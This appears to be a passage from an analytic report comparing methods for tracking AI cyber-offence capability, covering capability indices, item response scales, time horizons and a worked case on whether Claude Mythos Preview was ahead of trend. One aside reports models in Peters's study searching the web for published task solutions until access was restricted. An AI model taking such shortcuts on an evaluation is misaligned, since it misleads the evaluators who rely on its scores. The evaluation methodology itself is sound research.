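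That error can be large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on the general index, which uses different units, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. pointestimate's conversions imply a trend of roughly 1.15 points a month, so the interval covers about six months of progress. A single benchmark can also shift the estimate noticeably. Removing the programming test SWE-bench Pro from pointestimate's expanded estimate for Mythos Preview lowered the score by 0.9 points, which is about 0.8 months of a two-month lead.

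The index gives more weight to benchmarks whose scores are more sensitive to a model's ability. A score changes with ability at a rate of α·p(1 − p), and with least squares a benchmark's weight in a model's estimate is the square of that rate. On two equally steep benchmarks, a score of 50% has about 28 times the weight of a score of 95%. This is an advantage over the median, because saturated benchmarks, which contain little information about a strong model, get little weight. But it also means that one or two unsaturated benchmarks may largely determine a leading model's place on the scale.

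Unlike in pooling, the new model's scores also help set the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes. Analysts should leave the new model out when they fit the trend line, but that doesn't remove this influence. They can check its size by estimating the difficulties and slopes from older models only, then placing the new model on that fixed scale.

### The contents of the Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI built its Cyber-ECI in June 2026 with a modified version of this method. The index draws on fifteen benchmarks or suites. AISI's four difficulty tiers enter separately, as do OpenAI's old and new CTF set-ups, so there are about twenty series if AISI's two ranges also count separately:

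| Kind of test | Series | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | AISI's four tiers, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's two sets | 8 |
| Exploiting weaknesses in software | CVE-Bench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench, XBOW's web test | 6 |
| Cyber ranges and whole attacks | The Last Ones, Cooling Tower, OpenAI's ranges, CyScenarioBench | 4 |
| Writing commands | NL2Bash | 1 |
| Defence | CTI-REALM | 1 |

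NL2Bash is a simple test in which a model turns a plain-English instruction into a command. Its scores, like those on InterCode-CTF, come from Lyptus Research's study of time horizons. Such easy tests provide little information about the newest models, but they help to estimate the abilities of older ones.

Some series report pass@1 results, and others report pass@8, pass@12 or pass@16. This would distort a plain average, but the index accounts for it. More attempts make a benchmark easier, so the fit gives it a lower difficulty. The method can't correct for mixed conditions within one series, such as a leaderboard that combines results from different scaffolds.

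After scoring the models, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. Much of that lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges.

### Missing and selected scores

An index can handle missing results if they are missing by accident, but developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a model is exactly on trend and takes six tests, and the lead estimated from each test has an error of 2 months. If the developer publishes only the best three results, the model will look about 1.4 months ahead of the trend on average.

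Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of benchmarks can affect an estimate. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI evaluated it in spring 2026 on a suite chosen before the results were in, and found it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. Selection may not explain the whole six-month difference, because CAISI also used unpublished tasks, whose solutions the model was much less likely to have seen in training.

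Ho and colleagues looked for this bias across general benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability twice, first from benchmarks on which a leading developer had reported results and then from benchmarks on which none had. The first estimate averaged 0.12 units higher. A random division of the benchmarks could easily have produced this gap (the average p-value was 0.22), so the test doesn't prove any bias. But 0.12 units is two to three months of progress, depending on the slope used, so the test is too weak to rule out a bias as large as some of the leads in dispute.

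The known gaps in the Cyber-ECI mostly disadvantage Mythos Preview. The model was the only one to complete AISI's Cooling Tower range, but AISI didn't publish its average number of steps, so Epoch AI couldn't enter the result. Epoch AI also left out Anthropic's tests of how often models could run arbitrary code, which appeared just before publication and had no known ceiling.

Other gaps make the comparison less certain without favouring either side. The CVE-Bench results and OpenAI's CTF and range results come from OpenAI's own system cards. They help rank OpenAI's models against one another but don't compare any of them directly with Mythos Preview. Two of the most favourable results are also among the hardest to check. Mythos Preview's perfect score on SCONE-bench comes from a remark by Anthropic that the model had exploited every weakness tested, and Epoch AI couldn't confirm any details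 of XBOW's test beyond its published chart.

### Overlapping tests and a single defensive one

Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in the index, even though this adds no information. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which comes from using average scores rather than results on individual tasks.

AISI's four tiers are a mild case. They differ in difficulty, so each helps measure models of a different strength, and the easiest ones have little effect on a leading model's estimate. But all four come from the same evaluator and scaffold, so an error in AISI's set-up would count four times. Epoch AI also read all their values off published charts.

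Epoch AI prepared the ExploitBench data so that each of the benchmark's 41 vulnerabilities could be a separate entry in the index, but decided to use a single entry instead. Separate entries would have made up about two thirds of all the series in the index. Even as single entries, ExploitBench and ExploitGym overlap because both include vulnerabilities in the V8 engine, so large gains on both are not fully independent evidence that a model has improved.

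The Cyber-ECI is best read as an index of offensive skill, because CTI-REALM is its only defensive test. The April version of Mythos Preview has no score on CTI-REALM. pointestimate found that the early checkpoint was almost exactly on trend on that test, but this is weak evidence about the later one.

### Several skills in one number

The assumption that one number can describe a model's ability works fairly well for general benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But its errors tended to differ by model family. Several Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse than predicted on identifying where photographs were taken, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had earlier analyzed much the same data and found a second dimension of ability, naming it "Claudiness".

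CAISI's results suggest that something similar happens within cybersecurity:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |

Mythos Preview's odds of success are nearly twice those of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and about a fifth lower on CTF-Archive. The CTF-Archive difference alone could be due to chance. But Opus 4.8 is also much worse than GPT-5.5 at CTFs and about equal at exploit development, so both comparisons suggest that the two Anthropic models are stronger at exploit development than at CTFs, relative to GPT-5.5.

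In that case, the ranking depends on the mix of tests. If an index averaged the logit differences with equal weight on both benchmarks, Mythos Preview would be ahead of GPT-5.5. If CTF-Archive counted three times as much as ExploitBench, the two models would tie. Neither weighting is correct in general. An evaluator worried about new exploits should give more weight to ExploitBench, and could avoid the problem by publishing a separate index for each skill. That would be hard because each index would need data from enough models that had taken several tests of the same kind.

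### How CAISI and Anthropic combine scores

CAISI works with individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. Its method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. The chance p that model i solves task j follows from

logit(p) = θ_i − δ_j

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Unlike in Ho and colleagues' formula, there is no slope, so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. On its published scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 in the spring evaluation and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

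CAISI gives every benchmark within a subject the same weight, so a benchmark with 285 tasks counts no more than one with 41. Splitting a benchmark in two would still increase its influence. CAISI's greater advantage over the Cyber-ECI is that it runs the tests itself and controls the scaffold and token budget. It also predicts some missing results. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the CTF-Archive tasks, and CAISI estimated its score of 32% from those. Such an estimate adds no new evidence about the model and depends on the single-ability assumption.

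In the spring evaluation, cybersecurity was one of five equally weighted subjects, along with software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore reflects all five subjects, not hacking ability alone. By July, CAISI was publishing a separate cyber scale based on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, and it used older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench to extend the scale back in time.

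The cyber scale sometimes relies on a single test. For Kimi K3, CAISI had only ExploitBench results, so it published a wider confidence interval. Even the wider interval may be too narrow if it reflects only the small number of tasks. For example, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 look about equally capable on ExploitBench, but they differ on CTFs, and the size of that difference can't be inferred from ExploitBench's 41 weaknesses.

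Anthropic's index also uses Ho and colleagues' method, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but its scores aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's. Opus 4.6 scores about 152.5 on Anthropic's index and 155.2 on Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the scores differ because Anthropic's index has more programming and multi-step tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

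METR has since examined Anthropic's index from inside the company. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but the cause was uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

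Neither that acceleration nor Anthropic's newest published trends are specific to cybersecurity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses trends in the general index and in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss is a particularly poor guide to hacking ability because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different cyber scores.

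## Using human task time instead of percentage scores

A capability index puts many benchmarks on one scale, but its units mean nothing outside the index. An official can't tell from a score of 155 what a model can do. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring models in a unit anyone can understand, the time people take to do the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

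Unlike a percentage, a time horizon also has no upper limit, so evaluators can keep adding longer tasks as models improve. In practice, the longest task they have limits the horizon they can measure.

### From attempts to a horizon

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, which take a person from one second to 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model picks out which of four files contains a script. In an eight-hour task, it must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without such timings, METR used its researchers' estimates.

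Each model then made about eight attempts at every task, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

logit(p) = β · (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the logit is 0 and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logit of 80% is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is

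h₈₀ = h · e^(−1.386/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.86, its 80% horizon is 24 minutes and its chance of completing an eight-hour task is 23%. METR found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so readers need to check which one an evaluator reports.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

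Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, while a fit that treats the attempts as independent predicts about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

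### From horizons to months ahead

The next step is to plot the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here, t is the release date in months, h₀ is the horizon at month 0, and T is the doubling time. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, which METR fitted by least squares. METR found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at a similar rate, every 204 days.

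A new model's lead is the number of doublings between its horizon and the predicted one, multiplied by the length of a doubling:

months ahead = T · log₂(observed horizon / predicted horizon)

A model with four times the predicted horizon is two doublings ahead of the trend. That is a lead of 9.4 months if the doubling time is 4.7 months, or 16 months if the doubling time is 8 months.

The doubling time also changes the prediction. Suppose a model exactly on the trend had a one-hour horizon, and a new model released six months later has a four-hour horizon. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the predicted horizon for the new model is 2.4 hours, so it is 3.4 months ahead of the trend. With a doubling time of 8 months, the predicted horizon is 1.7 hours, and the lead is 10 months. A slower trend increases the lead because it lowers the prediction and makes each extra doubling equal to more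 months. The doubling time therefore needs as much scrutiny as the new model's score.

### Four estimates for hacking tasks

Peters, a software engineer, first applied METR's method to a broad set of hacking tasks in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (July 2025). The study used 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks consist of command-line exercises that take an expert seconds or minutes. The other three, including Cybench, are capture-the-flag sets. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months and reached six minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

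Peters called this a rough research note, and its methods were rough. Each model made one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 25 times. Only Cybench came with recorded human times. Peters estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model, relying on it most for the long, complex tasks. Several times, models searched the web for published solutions until Peters restricted their access. The small model o4-mini also came out slightly ahead of the flagship models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably by luck, since few tasks were longer than about ten minutes. The trend line excludes o4-mini, although a strict rule for record-setting models would have included it.

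Peters later announced an extension with Jack Payne that would add real software weaknesses, several attempts per task and time estimates from a paid security expert. Lyptus Research's 2026 study made some of these improvements. It added CVE-Bench and CyberGym to Peters's five benchmarks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times for a new set of 291 tasks. The Decoder reports that the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

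*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* put GLM-5, an open-weight model, 5.7 months behind the closed models. In the study, models' time horizons have also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so on that trend GLM-5's horizon is about half that of a closed model released at the same time.

Peters and Lyptus Research both started their series in 2019 and used many of the same tasks, but Peters found that horizons doubled about every five months, while Lyptus found 9.8 months. Much of the difference comes from the oldest models. Working back from a six-minute horizon in June 2025 at Peters's rate gives about 0.03 seconds for November 2019, when the full GPT-2 was released. Working back from three hours in February 2026 at Lyptus's rate gives nearly a minute for the same date. Peters's shortest task takes half a second, so the 0.03-second figure is an extrapolation below anything the tasks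 could measure. A trend that starts in 2024 is the better baseline for a model released in 2026, because GPT-2's poor performance at typing commands is a poor guide to what such a model can do.

AISI reports 80% horizons on its narrow cyber tasks, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The human task times come from timed expert completions for more than a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. With the leave-one-out range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, a model with four times the predicted horizon, or two doublings, would be 8.2 to 10 months ahead of the trend. But the drop in the estimate from 8 months to 4.7 within three months was much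 larger than that range.

The table sets the cyber estimates beside METR's for software. The last column holds the predicted horizon fixed.

| Study | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Lead if horizon is 4 times the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3-fold | 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | 19.6 months |
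| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | 11.4 months |
| AISI | Estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 16 months |
| AISI | Estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 9.4 months |
| METR, software | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months | 3.4-fold | 13.6 months |
| METR, largely software | Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 7.2 months |

### Six minutes or three hours

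Lyptus Research's best horizon is about 30 times as long as Peters's. Eight months of progress at a doubling every 5.7 months would account for only a factor of 2.6. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in how the studies measured the models and the people.

Task times depend heavily on who is timed. For Cybench, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each task in an international competition, and these times also anchored many of the estimates for other tasks. METR averaged the successful attempts of hired professionals with about five years' experience. On some problems from METR's own software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that software. A difference that large could by itself explain why the six-minute horizon Peters found was only about a tenth of the one METR had found for software. Peters later agreed that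 the fast competition times could be a significant cause. Competition times can also be too long, since a team may have spent part of the time on other tasks.

In a live competition, an analyst can openly choose which human teams to compare AI agents with. *Cyber Apocalypse*, held in March 2025, included 8,129 human teams and four AI agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) measures the agents' 50% horizon against the top 1% of the human teams. A slower comparison group would have given the same agents a longer horizon.

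Hacking may also be harder for models than programming tasks that take humans the same amount of time. Peters suggests that an attack often fails at a single wrong step without revealing why, whereas a programmer can usually run the code and read the error message. The token budget also affects the measured time horizon. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon more than tripled when Lyptus Research reran its failed tasks with a larger budget.

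The same model can get different horizons even within one organisation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives o3 a horizon of 78 minutes on the original tasks with new test software, and 121 minutes on an enlarged set of tasks. At a doubling time of about four months, this difference equals two and a half months of progress. A horizon from one study therefore can't be judged against another study's trend line.

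### Estimated times

Many of the human times behind these figures are guesses, including most of those in AISI's suite and Peters's study, and 29% of those in METR's enlarged set. Guesses are most common for the longest tasks, which are the ones that test the newest models. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for its longest tasks.

Many errors in human task times don't change how many months ahead of the trend a model appears. If every human time is ten times too long, the observed and predicted horizons are both ten times too long, and their ratio stays the same. Even an error that grows steadily with task length can cancel out. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks and gradually become too long, reaching twice the true time for 16-hour tasks. A true doubling time of 4.7 months would then appear as 4.3. But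 the new model's lead in doublings would also appear about 10% larger, so its lead in months would be unchanged.

Errors in human task times are most dangerous when they affect only the longest tasks. If those times are twice as long as they should be and the others are correct, a new model whose horizon falls among the longest tasks can appear to gain up to one extra doubling over its predecessors. A doubling takes 4.7 months on AISI's trend, so this error could make an ordinary model look exceptional.

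*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times affects METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

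These results support using doubling times more than they support any one model's lead. A 2.3-fold error that affected only the tasks near a new model's horizon could add or remove up to 5.6 months on AISI's trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the times for long tasks would be too short, and true progress would be faster than METR's trend suggests.

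AISI defends human times as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. This is a fair argument for timing people, but it is much weaker for tasks where an expert only guessed the time. The best remedy is to time people on more of the long tasks, although each successful attempt at a 12-hour task takes an expert more than a working day. Until then, an analyst can recalculate the lead with the estimated times halved and doubled, and report the range.

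### Long for people, hard for models

A second objection is that a task can take a person a long time without being hard for a model. A model can read thousands of lines of code in moments, but may miss something a person would notice immediately. AISI acknowledges such mismatches and calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance".

How much this matters depends on how well human time predicts success across all the tasks. In METR's original data, it predicted a task's average success rate across models well, with an R² of 0.83 (1 would be a perfect fit). Nguyen and Fithian also found a strong relationship overall, but it nearly disappears for tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, then drew a flexible curve of difficulty against human time. The curve is nearly flat in that range, so a half-hour task is hardly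 more difficult for a model than a two-minute one.

On METR's tasks, a model can therefore go from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one with only a small gain in ability, even though that is almost two doublings, or about nine months at AISI's pace. Other models may need a much larger gain for the same two doublings. Nguyen and Fithian studied software tasks, and cyber tasks may have a flat stretch elsewhere or not at all. A flat stretch could still affect AISI's trend, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon is in that range.

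The objection doesn't undermine the general finding of fast progress, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential. They estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. The flat stretch covers only some of the tasks, while the estimate of a model's ability draws on all of them. An analyst who doubts the human times can therefore calculate a new model's lead from the abilities instead, much as CAISI does with its own scale. If this lead differs a lot from the one based on human time, human time is probably a poor measure of difficulty somewhere between the old horizons and the new one.

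Even an accurate time horizon applies only to tasks like those in the suite. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks, and neither the people nor the models know the project beforehand. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones that take people equally long, but have improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that a horizon from tidy capture-the-flag tasks overstates what a model could do in a real company's network, while the trend may be about right. METR's evidence comes from software work without an active opponent, so it supports cyber trends only indirectly.

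### Few long tasks

The last major weakness is the small number of long tasks. AISI has only six that take eight hours or more, so one or two that happen to suit a model can change its horizon considerably. METR has had a similar problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used at the time.

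Comparing models cancels part of this uncertainty. METR points out that an unusually easy selection of tasks raises the horizons of all models, so it trusts the slope of its trend more than any single horizon. Less of the uncertainty cancels for a new model far ahead of its predecessors, because its horizon depends mostly on long tasks that the older models nearly always failed, while their horizons depend on shorter tasks that the new model nearly always solves.

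Adding long tasks can narrow the interval around a model's estimate, but it can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An evaluator who adds tasks therefore has to rerun the older models on them and compare the new model only with the revised trend.

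### Software as a cross-check

METR's software engineering data is a useful check on cyber trends because software engineering overlaps with hacking and the data is more extensive than any cyber series. Using METR's results without Mythos Preview, AISI calculated that 80% horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own figure for cyber tasks over that period was 4.7 months, with a leave-one-out range that includes 4.2. The two series use different tasks and mostly different testers, so their agreement is good evidence that cyber horizons were doubling in well under half a year.

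METR's newest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is a doubling time of about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about sixfold at AISI's 4.7 months. METR made its estimate nine months after AISI's, using newer models and harder tasks, so the difference doesn't show that models are improving faster at programming than at hacking.

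Using 3.6 months as the baseline for a model released in spring 2026 would also be a mistake, because that figure is partly based on models released later. AISI's February figure is out of date for a model released at the end of 2026, so an analyst would need a new cyber series. METR's estimate is a reason to expect that series to be steeper, but can't replace it.

There is some reason to expect models' cyber and software abilities to keep improving together. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check whether a model has captured a flag or written a working exploit. Progress may be slower in the parts of an attack that depend on judgement, such as choosing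 a target or deciding when to stop. One of the similarly open-ended tasks in METR's update required models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

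## Worked case: was Claude Mythos Preview ahead of trend?

Four analyses from May and June 2026 together use most of the methods described so far to compare Mythos Preview with earlier progress. pointestimate pooled the model's leads on separate benchmarks, AISI measured time horizons, and Epoch AI built an index. The fourth analysis, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), is testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose six member firms include Anthropic and OpenAI.

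| Analysis | Date (2026) | Data | Method | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointestimate | May | AISI's tests, CTI-REALM, CyberGym | Median of the leads on each benchmark | 0.75 months ahead (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.36 months ahead (90th percentile 4.8) |
| AISI | May | Narrow cyber tasks, 2.5 million tokens each | 80% time horizon | Well above the 8-month and 4.7-month doubling trends | Also well above both |
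| Meserole | 4 June | A programming benchmark and a history of AI-found weaknesses | Comparison with a 2025 forecast | In line with long-term trends | In line with long-term trends |
| Epoch AI | 11 June | About fifteen cyber benchmarks | Line through an index since early 2025 | 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5) |

For GPT-5.5, the estimates from the two analyses that give figures in months differ by only about a month and a half, and each lies within the other's range. For Mythos Preview, the estimates differ by more than six months, and the ranges barely touch. Epoch AI gives about a 5% chance that the lead was below 3 months, while pointestimate gives a 10% chance that it was above 2.6. The analyses also differ on which of the two models was further ahead.

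AISI did not say how many months ahead of trend the models were, but its trend allows a rough comparison. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model 0.75 months ahead has a horizon only 12% longer than predicted, and a model seven months ahead has one 2.8 times as long as predicted. AISI wrote that both models had "significantly outperformed" the trend, which seems too strong a description for a 12% gap.

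A precise figure would be hard to get from AISI's tests because the models solved nearly all of the long tasks. Even with the small token budget, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests can't show at what length either model would start to fail.

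Press coverage made the result sound broader than it was. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability* reported that two independent studies had found the models outpacing every trend line. The trend finding came only from AISI, which based it on one suite of tasks. The other study came from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Project Glasswing partner, and the article mentions no trend line from it.

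### The Frontier Model Forum's position

Meserole's main evidence is a forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark with many faulty problems. In early 2025, a team of researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% in early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%. Meserole describes that score as only slightly above the forecast.

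Mythos Preview is much further ahead of the trend in actual scores than it is of the forecast, because earlier models had fallen behind the forecast. Suppose the starting score of 60% belongs to January 2025 and the forecast of 87% to January 2026. A logit line through those two points reaches 91% in April 2026, so a score of 93% that month is 2.5 months ahead. If the actual score of 80% replaces the forecast, the line reaches only 84% in April, which puts the same 93% almost a year ahead. pointestimate's fit to the actual records gave a lead of ten months.

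Neither comparison is good evidence about hacking. The benchmark tests programming, and Mythos Preview scored higher than the benchmark's faulty problems should allow. Meserole also cites a series of real weaknesses that AI systems had found since 2024. These show that the skill was growing, but Meserole doesn't fit a trend to them.

The testimony better supports the more modest claim that policymakers had good reason to expect models with strong cyber skills. Meserole wanted Congress to strengthen the channels companies and governments use to share information, and that argument doesn't depend on whether Mythos Preview was a few months early. The Forum's members have a stake in how Congress sees their models, but the testimony also contradicts one member, Anthropic, which had announced a leap.

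### Scores on individual benchmarks

On CTI-REALM, the defensive benchmark, Mythos Preview scored almost exactly what the logit-linear trend predicted. On AISI's narrow tasks, its estimated lead over the trend was roughly two months, with wide uncertainty.

CyberGym is the best evidence that Mythos Preview was on trend. The model scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and pointestimate found Mythos Preview almost exactly on the trend line. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so the standard error of each score is only about one percentage point.

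Two earlier scores are enough for a rough check. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, gives 17.9% for the best single model when the benchmark came out in June 2025. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 74%. A straight line through the logits of these two scores predicts 84.4% for April, slightly more than Mythos Preview achieved. Its gain of nine percentage points in two months was therefore ordinary given how fast scores on this benchmark were already rising.

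The faulty tasks on CyberGym might still hide a lead. The table repeats the calculation with different assumptions about the highest achievable score.

| Assumed ceiling | Mythos Preview's lead on CyberGym |
|---|---|
| 100% | −0.3 months |
| 95% (Epoch AI's assumption) | 0.0 months |
| 88% | 1.1 months |
| 86% | 1.9 months |

The ceiling can't be much lower than 86%, because GPT-5.5-Cyber has scored 85.6%. Faulty tasks could therefore hide a lead of about two months, but probably not a lead of seven months.

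The exploit-development tests show much larger gains. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved more than ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. GPT-5.5 solved about three quarters as many as Mythos Preview, so both models share most of this jump. The gap between them is wider on ExploitBench. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a security tester's essay replying to pointestimate, reports that Mythos Preview took full control of the program on 16 to 18 of 41 weaknesses, against one or two for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview also made a large gain on SCONE-bench, where its score was perfect.

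### Why the estimates differ

Several differences between the analyses could explain the six-month gap. In the table, "documented" means a source names the cause. The sizes are inferred from the published figures, since nobody has rerun either analysis with the other's data.

| Possible cause | Status | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Early or April checkpoint | Documented by Epoch AI | Large, perhaps four months |
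| Newer, harder benchmarks | Documented by Epoch AI | Large, but hard to separate from the checkpoint |
| Ceilings | Documented for two benchmarks; the effect is inferred | Up to two months on CyberGym |
| Start of the trend line | Inferred | Small, and probably in the wrong direction |
| Median of leads or an index | Inferred | Possibly a month or two |
| Choice of release date | Documented by pointestimate as a source of error | Little or none, as both seem to use 7 April |

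The two analyses nearly agree on GPT-5.5, which helps narrow down why they disagree on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's methods and choice of tests gave GPT-5.5 a lead about 1.6 months longer than pointestimate's did. If they had added the same amount to Mythos Preview's lead, it would have been about 2.4 months rather than seven. The other 4.6 months must come from something that affected Mythos Preview more than GPT-5.5.

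The checkpoint is the obvious candidate explanation, because pointestimate's AISI and CTI-REALM scores came from the early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that version very close to GPT-5.5, which it estimated to be three months ahead of trend. In the same index, the April version is therefore about four months further ahead than the early one. This is close to the unexplained 4.6 months, though both figures are rough.

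Some of those four months may still come from the tests, because the two versions were scored on different ones. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out after most of the early comparisons, and they measure the skill at which the April version seems strongest. Epoch AI says most of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so the two models looked more alike than they were. Running the early version on ExploitBench would show how much of the gain came from later training and how much from the harder test.

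Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, and the use of an early checkpoint can't explain this. A commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* noted that, as far as they knew, the CyberGym score came from the version launched in April. The lead was more likely small because CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known weaknesses, which several could already do well. The same commenter says that METR also tested the early version. This may be why adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data only shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0 in AISI's calculation.

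The trend line's start date probably explains very little of the difference between the estimates. Epoch AI fitted its line to models since early 2025, a period of fast progress, so the late start should have brought its estimate closer to pointestimate's. CyberGym's series is just as recent because the benchmark dates from June 2025.

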